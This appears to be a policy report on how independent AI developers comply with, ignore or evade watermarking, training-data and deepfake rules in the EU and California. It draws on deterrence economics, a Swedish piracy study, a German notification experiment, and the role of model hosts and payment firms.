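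| Type of system | Tested | With marking in at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Apps and sites using a model through another company's service | 15 | 6 |
| Models and Spaces on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and sites that do not say whose model they use | 15 | 3 |

The Hugging Face group is the most relevant to independent developers. It consisted of five popular models that visitors could try on the model's own page, and five trending Spaces. None of the models produced marked images, but two of the Spaces did, including one by the user NihalGazi that embedded metadata. Ten systems are too few for a reliable percentage, and the group is not a sample of hobbyists, since it included Spaces from ByteDance and Black Forest Labs.

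Visible labels were even rarer. Four systems automatically added one to deepfakes. Another five made the label optional or added it only for non-paying users, and these nine systems together make up the 18% that the study reports. None of the nine was on Hugging Face.

The study helps explain why small developers fall short. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply a watermarking tool with the code for their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no trace of it in many systems built on those models. A developer who loads the weights into her own program does not automatically get the watermark, so Dana would have to know the tool exists and add it to her Space.

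The researchers suggest that companies build a watermark into the model, so that developers who build on it have the watermark by default unless they remove it. This would probably improve compliance among hobbyists more than reminders would. It would not stop someone determined to remove the watermark, and simple metadata is lost even more easily.

The results could be too pessimistic, because the team may have missed watermarks that providers never disclosed and may have destroyed some pictures' metadata when saving them. The results are also old, but there seems to be no later count for image generators, and the full duty is too new for anyone to have measured compliance with it.

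The first evidence since August is about how a large company watermarks text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic began to watermark text from models released after 2 August and promised to include its older models by 2 December. By 8 November, Anthropic listed watermarks for two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Small developers had to meet the same deadline with fewer staff.

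Even then, outsiders could not easily check the claim. Anthropic offered its detection tool only to selected organisations, and the researchers did not qualify. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require independent audits of watermarks. About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice that commits them to providing detection tools, but each could still control access to its own.

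Open-source developers may be easier to audit for watermarks. Rijsbosch's team used a public detector to find six watermarks that the providers had not disclosed. An auditor could run the same detector on Dana's pictures without asking her.

### Training-data disclosures in California

California's AB 2013 also requires a description of training data, and it applies even to people who substantially modify someone else's generative system. Among the large companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Anthropic's was the most detailed, but none was specific enough for a person to find out whether a company had used their work or personal information. xAI objected to the law, arguing that disclosure would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods.

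The law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote in January that many smaller developers had apparently been waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to show what a disclosure should look like. The firm also advised companies that modify other people's models to check whether the law covers them, which suggests that some had not yet done so.

No one appears to have audited small developers under AB 2013. Kapitsaki found that only 3.47% of popular dataset cards describe their source data, which is a bad sign because California asks for much the same information. But her figure can't be used as a compliance rate, because the people who publish datasets are often not the people who offer generators to Californians. A developer who has already filled in the European template could reuse most of it, so the Californian duty should take developers like Pleias very little extra work.

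### Withdrawn models and licences that exclude Europe

Some developers have avoided a duty by ending their involvement with a model. The clearest case is Stability AI, which retired Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. In an announcement quoted by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the company said it wanted both to "clean up and consolidate" its range and to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in 2026. The study does not date the announcement, but the wording shows that it came before those requirements took effect.

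Stability AI gave up little by withdrawing these models. Both came out in late 2022 and had long since been replaced, so the Act may only have brought forward a decision the company would have made anyway. Because the models were released before August 2025, they would not have needed a training-data summary until August 2027. People who had already downloaded the weights could also keep using them. A developer withdrawing a popular new model, or a volunteer group shutting down because of the Act, would be much stronger evidence of the law's effect.

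A developer can also exclude a region in the licence. Meta did this in September 2024 with the versions of Llama 3.2 that can process images. Its terms did not license those models to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that contained them. Tencent went further in December 2024. The licence for its video model HunyuanVideo does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

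Neither company is an independent developer, but such terms also affect independent developers. A hobbyist in Berlin has no permission to fine-tune HunyuanVideo. Dana may use it at home in Canada, but she would breach the licence if she distributed her version to people in Europe. The AI Act may not be the only reason for the exclusions, because AI companies were also worried about European data protection law at the time.

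Both companies have since published training-data summaries for newer models, and the AI Accountability Lab has graded those for Meta's Muse Glimmer and Tencent's Hy3. The companies would have little reason to write a summary for a model they intended to keep out of Europe completely. But a summary does not determine what the licence allows, and licence terms can change between releases, so anyone who plans to modify a model should read the licence for that exact version.

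It is unclear how many independent developers have copied these exclusions. The Passau team put all statements about responsibility into one category, so its count would not separate cards that ban European users from cards that only remind them of the law. The study also excluded gated repositories, where developers could most easily turn Europeans away.

### Investigations and fines

The AI Office used its investigative powers for the first time on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One concerned safety and security, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training-data summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

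The Commission has not named the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report of 11 October, says the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 says the replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq links the figure of 30 to training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and it seems more likely that 30 companies had failed to publish a training-data summary than that 30 had models dangerous enough for the safety rules to apply.

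A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law, and neither account reports a fine or names an independent developer. Some of the 30 companies could still be quite small. The Lab's December list of missing summaries covers only 13 providers, so most companies that received a letter either published a summary afterwards or were never on the list.

The letters may have prompted some of the larger companies to publish summaries. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, its tracker also listed summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The timing fits, but these companies may have been preparing their summaries already, and the Lab had four more months to search.

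Companies that had talked informally to the AI Office did not receive the request about training data. This is a sensible way to reward cooperation, but it favours developers who have someone who can contact the Office. A volunteer group may not have known that it could have such talks.

Cases about marking would be harder to find. According to Mondaq, national authorities, not the AI Office, enforce the rules for most AI systems. If one of these authorities wrote to Dana about her unmarked pictures and she fixed the problem, there might never be a public record. Small cases like this could already exist, but probably not many, because the duty is so recent.

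A small company that receives a request from the AI Office should answer it carefully, even if it has ignored the Act until then. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a careless reply could cause more trouble than the missing summary.

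## What makes a small developer comply, ignore the law or avoid it?

Small developers probably break AI rules more often because they have never heard of them than because they have decided that breaking them is worthwhile. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with German website owners. Only about one in eight of those surveyed had known about the fault that put them in breach of privacy law. Fear of punishment also affects whether people comply, but in Sweden it faded within months when hardly any cases reached court.

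The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz identified three reasons companies break rules: it is profitable, they are too badly organised to comply, or they think a rule is unreasonable. Individual developers can break rules for the same reasons.

### Weighing the cost against the penalty

The economic explanation goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, reprinted from a 1968 article). Becker treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person does it if she expects to gain more than from other uses of her time and money. Her choice depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and all other influences, such as her legal income and her willingness to do something illegal.

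In the simplest version, a developer complies if:

cost of complying < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a rule costs $2,000 to follow and breaking it carries a penalty of $5,000 a day, the amount originally enacted in California's AI Transparency Act. A developer who breaks the rule for 30 days would, if penalized, owe $150,000. Complying is therefore cheaper on average if the probability of a penalty is above 2,000 / 150,000, or about 1.3%. The $2,000 and the 30 days are invented, and nobody knows the real probability for any AI law. But no fine against an independent developer is publicly known, so someone who follows the news could easily conclude that the probability is below 1.3%.

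Governments can change this calculation by catching more people or by punishing them more severely. Becker notes that people with experience of the courts generally think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and he cites American data on seven serious crimes that fit this view. In his theory, this is true only if offenders like taking risks.

Enormous fines deter only people who could pay them. Lawmakers may still be tempted to threaten a few people with such fines rather than catch more offenders, because investigators and courts are expensive and raising the maximum fine costs almost nothing.

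### Developers who cannot pay

Economists call people "judgment-proof" if they can't pay the full amount a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a model of accidents to show that people have too little reason to be careful when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) explains that they also engage in the harmful activity too often.

If the developer in the example owns only $20,000, she can't lose more than that, so the break-even probability rises from 1.3% to 10%. If she owns only $5,000, it rises to 40%. Making the daily penalty ten times as large would lower the break-even probability to 0.13% for a company that could pay, but it would stay at 10% for the developer with $20,000.

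The AI Act has a similar problem, even though its fines adjust to the size of the business. Dana, the illustrator in Toronto with a turnover of €40,000, could be fined at most 3% of that, or €1,200, for unmarked images. If reliable marking took €600 worth of her time, complying would save her money only if she had more than a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine. A hobbyist with no turnover might risk no fine at all. But it is unclear whether someone without a business counts as a small firm, and if they don't, the €15 million maximum could apply. A regulator could also order either of them to take a generator offline, which may worry them more than the fine.

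As one remedy, Shavell considers requiring people to have a minimum amount of assets before they take part in a risky activity. For AI models, this would exclude most hobbyists, including many whose models could hardly hurt anyone. Prison can deter people without money, and the UK uses it for offences involving tools that generate child abuse images. Few people would support prison for a missing watermark. Becker also points out that prison costs the public money, whereas a fine mostly transfers it.

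People with few assets can still be careful, because losing $20,000 is a disaster for someone who owns nothing else. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that if people dislike risk, some who could not pay for all the harm they might cause will spend more on precautions than some who could.

If a person's satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the break-even probability for the developer with $20,000 falls from 10% to about 5%. For someone with $10 million, it stays at about 1.3%.

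A cautious developer can also withdraw the product. Suppose a hobbyist with $20,000 in assets runs a free image generator, and her enjoyment of it is worth $500 to her. She won't spend $2,000 to keep it legal. Even if risk doesn't bother her, she will close it once the probability of losing everything exceeds 2.5%, and if she is cautious, she will close it at a lower probability. At a probability of 3%, she would shut it down, while a company facing the full $150,000 penalty would comply, provided its product was worth more than $2,000 to it.

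Stricter enforcement could therefore reduce the number of illegal generators without making many hobbyists comply. It could also drive out careful hobbyists first, while those who don't worry about the law carry on.

### Sweden's law against file sharing

Sweden's experience in 2009 shows how individuals reacted when the risk of punishment suddenly seemed to rise. From 1 April that year, a new law let copyright holders ask a court to order an internet provider to name a user they suspected of illegal file sharing.

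Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% on the law's first day according to Adermon and Liang's *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), or by 30% according to The Local's *Anti-piracy law has little effect on internet use* (2010). To separate the law's effect from seasonal changes, Adermon and Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, where no such law took effect. They estimated that the law reduced Swedish traffic by 22.5% from April to June, 14.3% from July to September and 1.5% from October to December. The last estimate is too small to distinguish from chance.

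The published version, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), reports that Swedish internet traffic fell by an average of 16% over the first six months. File sharing made up about half of internet traffic in several other European countries at the time, so illegal sharing in Sweden may have fallen by roughly 30%. Music sales rose by 36% over the same period, which suggests that people were pirating less.

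Adermon and Liang think the effect disappeared because enforcement was weak. Five audiobook publishers demanded a user's identity on the day the law took effect. But by the time of the 2010 paper, only a few cases had been brought and all were under appeal, so no provider had handed over any information. Three providers had also announced they would delete the records linking users to their connections. File sharers probably realised they had overestimated the risk.

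Both the fall and the recovery have other possible explanations. In the same month, a Swedish court convicted four people behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, and the convictions may have frightened users as much as the law did. Some of the later traffic may have come from legal streaming services such as Spotify. In the 2010 paper, digital music sales were still unusually high at the end of the year, so some people may have stopped pirating for good once they had a convenient legal alternative.

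AI developers could react to new laws in the same way, with compliance rising at first and then falling if nothing happens to those who ignore them. But a brief scare could have a longer effect on marking than it had on piracy. File sharers had to decide whether to break the law every time they wanted a new album, whereas once Dana has added a watermarking tool to her Space, every later picture is marked unless she removes it. A scare would help less with duties that developers have to repeat for every model, such as writing a training-data summary.

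### Letters to website owners

A developer can weigh a penalty only if she knows the rule exists. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond when someone tells them they are breaking a rule.

Researchers scanned about 1.3 million German websites to check how they had set up Google Analytics, a tool that records how visitors use a site. German data protection authorities and a court considered it a breach of the GDPR to use the tool without switching on a setting that makes Google shorten visitors' internet addresses before storing them. The setting was off on 12.7% of the sites.

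The researchers then randomly divided 4,594 owners of faulty sites into a control group, which heard nothing, and 18 groups that received either a letter or an email. The message came from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group. It mentioned visitors' privacy, the GDPR, or the GDPR and its fines. After a month, the researchers sent a reminder to owners who had not fixed the fault.

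After two months, 56.6% of the owners contacted had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Legal warnings in letters from the law group worked best, with 76.3% of recipients fixing the fault. Emails about privacy from the computer scientists had the least effect, though 33.9% of recipients still fixed it. Overall, 60.3% of owners who were sent letters fixed the fault, compared with 49.1% of those who were sent emails, but the letters cost about €5,000 in postage.

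A later survey of the owners suggests that ignorance was the main problem. Only 12.7% of those who answered had known that the setting was off, and 19.5% had not known that their site used Google Analytics. Of the 54 owners who gave reasons for still not having fixed the fault, 22 said they had been unaware of it, 20 did not know how to fix it, and 12 said it wasn't a priority. People who answer a survey may be more cooperative than those who ignore it, so these figures could exaggerate how many owners meant well.

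Lack of skill mattered too. The researchers received questions from 204 owners, some of whom offered their login details so the researchers could fix their sites. About two-thirds of the owners who complied had used the researchers' free checking tool. This does not prove that the tool helped, and Maass and colleagues cite an experiment by Çetin's team in which offering such a tool made no significant difference.

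Of the owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics completely instead of adjusting the setting. This was an easy choice for people who never looked at the data, just as taking down an old Space would be for a hobbyist who had forgotten about it. Only 3.5% of the compliant sites had the fault again seven months later.

Earlier experiments were mostly about security faults, and their results were weaker. According to Maass and colleagues, notifications usually increased repairs but often left many systems unfixed, and in some experiments more than half the emails bounced. More people also knew about the problem beforehand, so knowing about a problem is clearly not always enough to make someone fix it. Li's team found that 46% of respondents had been aware of theirs, and all 17 people questioned by Durumeric's team already knew about Heartbleed, a security flaw that had been in the news.

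A campaign aimed at AI developers would probably work less well than the German one. German law requires most websites to publish their owner's contact details, and the researchers excluded sites that had none or gave a foreign address. On Hugging Face, developers who give no contact details or are based abroad would be some of the most important people to reach. The fault on the German sites was also easy to fix. Of the owners who used the checking tool and repaired their site, half did so within about two hours of their first check. A letter could persuade Dana to switch on a watermark, but it couldn't help a volunteer group reconstruct training records it never kept.

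How people respond to a message also depends on who sends it. Many website owners distrusted the messages, and 32 contacted the researchers to check that they were real. Hugging Face users have already reported one person for spam after a series of complaints about the AI Act. Developers would presumably be more likely to act on a letter from a national authority, especially if it explained exactly what to change.

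Regulators should also mention fines in their first letter. By mistake, the team sent reminders about fines to owners whose first letter from the law group had not mentioned them. About 30% of these owners then complied, compared with 45% of those whose first letter and reminder both mentioned fines. Some recipients may have recognised the letterhead and not read the reminder.

### Does it matter whether a rule seems fair?

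The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey the law mainly because they accept the authority of those who make and enforce it and think the process is fair, and much less because they fear punishment. If he is right, a regulator could improve compliance more by explaining a rule and listening to developers than by raising fines.

The German experiment provides some indirect support. Before the reminders, about 30% of owners who received the privacy message had fixed the fault, compared with 43% of those told that they were breaching the GDPR and 50% of those who also read about fines. Mentioning the law made about twice as much difference as mentioning the fine. Some owners may have believed that they ought to obey the law, but Maass and colleagues suspect that people were judging whether the sender could cause them trouble, and a letter from lawyers can be alarming even if it doesn't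 mention fines.

The Swedish case gives less support to Tyler's view. The law on file sharing was very unpopular, and in June 2009 the Pirate Party, which campaigned only on this issue, won 7% of the Swedish vote in the European Parliament election. Piracy still fell sharply, so people can obey a law they dislike when they are frightened enough. Once they were no longer afraid, those who thought the law was unjust had little reason to keep obeying it.

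AI developers will probably accept some rules more readily than others. Almost nobody defends tools for making child abuse images. Describing training data fits the values of many open-source developers, and groups like SpeakLeash did it before most large companies. But a duty to revoke licences conflicts with the principle that open-source licences are permanent, so even people who normally respect the law may resist it. Many hobbyists would also resent a regulator that fined one of them before it had fined a large laboratory for the same thing.

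### How a definition of openness changes what developers release

Developers can also respond to a law by changing what they publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study laws that favour open models, such as the AI Act. The two players are a "generalist", who creates a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who fine-tunes it for a particular use. Most independent developers would be specialists.

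Before the game starts, a regulator sets a threshold for openness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everything is public and anyone may use it for any purpose. The game then has three steps:

1. The players agree how to share the revenue from the finished product.
2. The generalist decides how open to make the model. If it is below the threshold, she pays a penalty, which can represent the cost of the duties that open models escape.
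3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model.

A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist has to pay more of the cost of running it. The generalist loses direct revenue by opening her model and has to spend more on preparing it for release. In return, she gains reputation and saves on running costs. She meets the threshold only if the penalty is at least:

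threshold × [(revenue share − reputation gain − running cost) × final performance + initial performance]

The final performance also represents the total revenue. Suppose the initial and final performance are both 1, the generalist's share is 0.5, her reputation gain is 0.1 and her running cost is 0.01. For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty has to be 0.5 × (0.39 + 1), or about 70% of the revenue. For a threshold of 0.25, it has to be only about 35%. These figures hold everything else fixed, but in the full model the revenue share and the final performance also change.

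If the penalty is too small, the generalist keeps her model closed and pays the penalty as a business expense. If it is large enough, she makes the model exactly as open as the threshold requires. But if the threshold and the penalty are both very high, she may not release anything. The specialist then has nothing to fine-tune, which is the worst outcome in the analysis.

Qiu and colleagues find that when the original model is weak, regulation can benefit both the company that releases it and the developer who adapts it, because the developer then improves the model enough to increase total revenue. When the original model is strong, a higher threshold for openness mainly helps the developer at the company's expense. Independent developers therefore have a reason to want large companies to face a moderately strict definition of openness, but not one so strict that the companies stop publishing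 weights.

The model also suggests that small developers who release their own models will react differently from large companies. Without regulation, the generalist opens her model completely if she would receive no share of the revenue from a closed version. Many hobbyists are already in that position and need no encouragement to open their models. The definition matters more to a start-up that publishes weights under a non-commercial licence and sells commercial rights. It would have to give up that income to qualify for the AI Act's exemption, so it might prefer to write the documentation.

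These results are theoretical, and real openness is harder to put on a single scale because code, weights, data and licence terms can each be open or closed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition between several generalists. They also assume that a developer below the threshold always pays the penalty, so nobody in the model can avoid it by falsely claiming to be open.

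### False claims and other ways around a rule

In practice, developers usually decide for themselves whether they qualify as open source. In an opinion article, *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that this makes the AI Act depend largely on their good faith. Critics call it "open-washing" when developers label a model open source even though its licence or missing components make the label inaccurate.

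Some false claims that a model is open are mistakes. A hobbyist uploading a fine-tuned model might choose the permissive Apache licence from a menu without realising that the original model's licence forbids commercial use. She can't grant rights she never had, so her model is not open despite the label. If she knows this and keeps the label to avoid paperwork, she is evading the rule.

Cerqueira Da Costa cites second-hand figures that seem to show how common the problem is. Of the Chinese open models he discusses, 97% have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. The Act's exemption does not depend on disclosing the data, so he goes too far in concluding that there is a clear gap between these models and the law's definition of open source.

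False claims about licences should be fairly easy to catch, since anyone can read the licence. Outsiders would find it much harder to check how much computing power a developer used. Cerqueira Da Costa expects the first fines to be for blatant open-washing and doubts that regulators have the resources to verify technical claims.

Staying below a threshold can be legal. The Commission's guidelines allow a company to stop fine-tuning just before it has used a third of the original training compute, but leaving some of the computing it used out of its records is evasion. Hobbyists rarely need to stop early or underreport their computing.

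Developers who move abroad usually still have to comply if they offer a system to people in Europe or California, but it is harder to collect a fine from someone with no local assets. Cerqueira Da Costa cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines. He adds that a developer who gives a model away loses no revenue if Europeans stop using it, so the threat of exclusion from the European market gives that developer little reason to comply.

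Publishing anonymously makes a penalty less likely, because a regulator first has to find out who the developer is. But an anonymous developer can't put the model on her CV, and she will find it harder to win a grant or sell support to businesses. Many people use a pseudonym simply because that is normal online, so an anonymous account is not evidence of evasion.

### Who has something to lose?

Small companies have the most conventional reasons to comply, since they can be fined and can lose customers. Arcee, which spent roughly $20 million on training, is easy to find and could probably pay a substantial fine. Companies like this also sell to other businesses, whose lawyers may ask for documentation before signing a contract. Losing a customer could cost more than the fine, and a customer can notice a missing document without an investigation. A start-up that is nearly bankrupt has less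 reason to comply, because it has little left to lose and may spend its last money on the product instead.

Non-profit and university laboratories have less revenue but depend on their reputations. Marin, for example, trains its models on donated computing power, and a donor might not want its name attached to an illegal release. Researchers at these laboratories also publish under their own names and usually want to work in the field for years. The laboratories should therefore find it worthwhile to comply even if they think a fine is very unlikely. A project could still fail to comply because its researchers don't know the rules and have nobody to ask.

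Volunteer groups have similar values but fewer resources. When members come and go, it may be nobody's job to read a new law, and the person who knows where the data came from may have left. If the group is not a legal entity, a regulator may also struggle to decide whom to fine. Clear templates and advance warnings would probably help these groups more than larger penalties would.

Individual hobbyists vary the most. One who uses her real name may worry about how her employer would react, particularly if she works for a technology company. Someone with a pseudonym and no income from the work has little to fear from a fine, but may have spent years building an audience. Losing the account could be worse for them than any realistic fine, which gives model hosts a kind of influence that regulators lack.

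A few developers reject the purpose of a rule. They include some who remove safety guardrails because they think users should decide what a model may generate. A letter explaining the law will not change their minds, and those who are anonymous and have few assets are hard to deter. But much of what these developers do is currently legal, and developers who forgot to add a watermark probably far outnumber them.

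## Can model hosts, payment firms and cloud providers secure compliance?

Model hosts can make an illegal model harder to find, and payment firms can push a host into changing its rules, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Models made to produce sexual images of real people are the best test, because researchers have counted them and almost nobody defends them. Hugging Face and Civitai, two of the largest hosts of image models, have removed hundreds of sexual-image models that anyone can still download from another site.

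Lawmakers turn to model hosts, payment firms and cloud providers because there are few of them. Hugging Face stores more than three million models, and many of the uploaders use pseudonyms or live where a regulator has no power. A regulator that can't find an uploader can still write to Hugging Face. A few card networks handle most online card payments, and a few cloud companies rent out much of the computing power for large training runs.

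The law requires only some of what these companies do:

| Measure | Who applies it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing rules | Model hosts | Private policy |
| Required metadata | Model hosts | Private policy; a Californian duty on AI disclosures starts in January 2027 |
| Gated downloads | Developers, using the host's settings | Private policy |
| Removal on notice | Model hosts | Law in the EU; US law covers intimate images but not models |
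| Payment refusal | Card networks and payment processors | Private policy |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud providers | US proposal from 2024 |

### Listing rules and metadata

Hugging Face's rules on what people may publish forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any other content published without their explicit consent. Civitai, which specialises in image models, prohibited sexually explicit images of identifiable people but allowed other models of celebrities until May 2025.

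In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined how well these rules worked. They collected data up to December 2024 on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images, so they had to judge each model's purpose from its name, tags and description.

They found 34,439 celebrity models with about 14.9 million downloads. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but this is a poor measure of how many were meant for sexual images, because uploaders had good reason to hide a forbidden purpose.

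Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 models from both hosts by hand, all based on the image models Stable Diffusion and Flux. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 models (18%) targeted identifiable people, compared with 197 of 5,158 (4%) on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the two sites also attract different users. Hugging Face was not enforcing its rule consistently, since none of the model cards in the study mentioned consent.

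A fairly small group uploaded most of Civitai's celebrity models. The study found 2,804 uploaders, of whom 1,397 had shared only one such model. The other 1,407 had uploaded about 96% of the total, and one of them had uploaded 975. A host with millions of users could remove most of these models by acting against fewer than 1,500 accounts, although some of those people would presumably open new ones.

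Regulators can also press a host to change its rules. Australia's online safety commissioner warned hosts, including Hugging Face, about models used to create sexual content involving children. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that Hugging Face changed its terms of service in response.

Metadata, the information that uploaders enter about a model, makes listing rules easier to enforce. Hawkins and colleagues could count Civitai's celebrity models only because uploaders had tagged them. But once a host bans a category, people who upload those models have a strong reason to stop using the tag. If they do, the host loses its easiest way of finding the models.

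Requiring metadata should work better for rules that developers don't mind following. If Hugging Face refused uploads with an empty licence field, for example, developers who had forgotten to declare a licence would have to choose one, and more of them could claim the AI Act's open-source exemption. This would cost Hugging Face very little.

### Gated downloads and removal on notice

Developers on Hugging Face can gate a model, so that visitors have to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms before downloading it. Some developers also approve each request themselves. Gating can help an honest developer keep a model away from people she doesn't trust, but it is optional, and someone who uploads an abusive model is unlikely to gate it to protect the victims. Anyone who passes the gate can also give the file to others.

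Gating could even create extra work under California's AI Transparency Act. The June 2026 version of SB 1000, the bill that amended the Act in September, limited the duty to revoke licences to "identifiable" licensees. Under those terms, if Dana, the illustrator in Toronto, gated her weights, she would have a list of names and might have to revoke a licence if she learned that a licensee had disabled the hidden disclosure.

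The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to let people report illegal content. A host that does not act on a clear report can lose its protection from liability. Hugging Face has a reporting mechanism, but Hawkins and colleagues suspected that the company mostly waited for complaints, because they found almost 200 models of identifiable people still online.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty covers images, including AI-generated ones, but not models. A woman could use the Act to get a sample image of herself removed from a model's page, but she would have to rely on the host's own rules to get the adapter that made it removed.

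Notices also tend to arrive late. The person depicted may never learn that a model of her exists, and strangers have little reason to report it. The celebrity models on Civitai had been downloaded about 430 times on average, so even if the host responded promptly to a complaint, hundreds of copies would often remain on other people's computers.

### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai sells a virtual currency called Buzz, which users spend on the site and give to each other as tips. Users can also post "bounties", offers to pay whoever makes the picture or model they want. The 2023 404 Media article *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* drew early attention to this feature.

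*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studies these requests. Most were for adapters rather than finished pictures, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. More than half were for sexually explicit content, and 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved adapters. An adapter is worse for the victim than a picture because its owner can keep generating new images of her.

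In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to recreate a real person's likeness. Around the same time, its payment processor suspended service because of non-consensual content on the site. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to both payment pressure and new regulations. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act that month, so the payment processor's effect on the ban cannot be separated from the law's.

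Payment pressure probably influenced Civitai more than its users. According to Hawkins and colleagues, all the celebrity models together had received tips worth about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Bounties may have paid better, but most of these uploaders can't have been doing it for the tips. Visa can put pressure on Civitai because the site needs income to pay for staff and servers, but it has no payments to refuse when a volunteer gives models away.

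Payment firms are less accountable than regulators. They can drop a customer without proving that anyone broke the law, and the affected developers have no right of appeal. They can also affect much more than the content they object to. In July 2025, the independent games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment firms raised concerns, including games that broke no rule.

Later that month, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because it considered the duties in the country's Online Safety Act too expensive for a company of its size. The withdrawal was lawful, but the host made the decision for all its British users, so a hobbyist who published only landscape styles lost access along with people looking for deepfakes.

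The evidence on what happened after Civitai's ban is incomplete. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that some banned models remained available after the removals. Biometric Update cites MIT Technology Review's finding that deepfake requests and responses were still on the site in early 2026.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* also includes a May 2026 search that found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names contained terms often associated with abusive images. Several of the terms are ordinary words that also appear in the names of harmless models, and the researchers warn that a matching name is not clear evidence of a model's purpose. No one seems to have repeated the count in *Deepfakes on Demand*, so the number of celebrity models the ban removed is unknown.

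### Identity checks by cloud providers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule.

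Dana lives in Canada, so she would have counted as a foreign customer and, unlike a hobbyist in Ohio, would have had to prove her identity before renting an American chip. The identity check had no computing threshold, so it would have applied even if she rented the chip for an afternoon to train a model on her own watercolours.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, was narrower. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. This rule would have affected almost no independent developers.

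Neither proposal would do much about sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can train an adapter in about 15 minutes on a home computer with a good graphics card, so they don't need a cloud provider. Identity checks make more sense for very large training runs, which need thousands of chips. But a company that rents 10,000 chips for nine months has already signed a contract and shown that it can pay, so the provider will normally know its name. The checks would mainly help to uncover customers renting chips for somebody else.

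### The first days of the EU ban

The EU's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. That day, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The announcement did not name Hugging Face, Civitai or any other model host.

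The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator tested the ten nudify sites with the most visits from the EU. Nine were still online when the ban took effect. Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, summarises the results:

- None of the sites refused the test photograph, which was itself AI-generated.
- Eight began to "undress" the person without payment, and five produced a nude image for free.
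- Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a simple box to tick.
- All ten used the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, and eight let visitors log in with a Google account.
- At least five accepted payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut.

The Greens campaigned for the ban and have an interest in making its enforcement look weak, but anyone could check these facts. They suggest that payment firms apply pressure selectively. Civitai lost its processor after years of press coverage, while several sites that exist only to digitally undress people could still take cards.

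The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, about 6.3 million of them from the EU. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a court filing's figure of over 200 million visits to nudify sites in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. The two figures cover different sites, so they do not show a trend, but they don't suggest that two years of public pressure had made such sites rare.

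Nobody seems to have published a test of Hugging Face or Civitai since the ban took effect two days ago. The most recent evidence on Hugging Face is from July. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that the research group AI Forensics found that seven of the site's nine most-used image-editing tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample.

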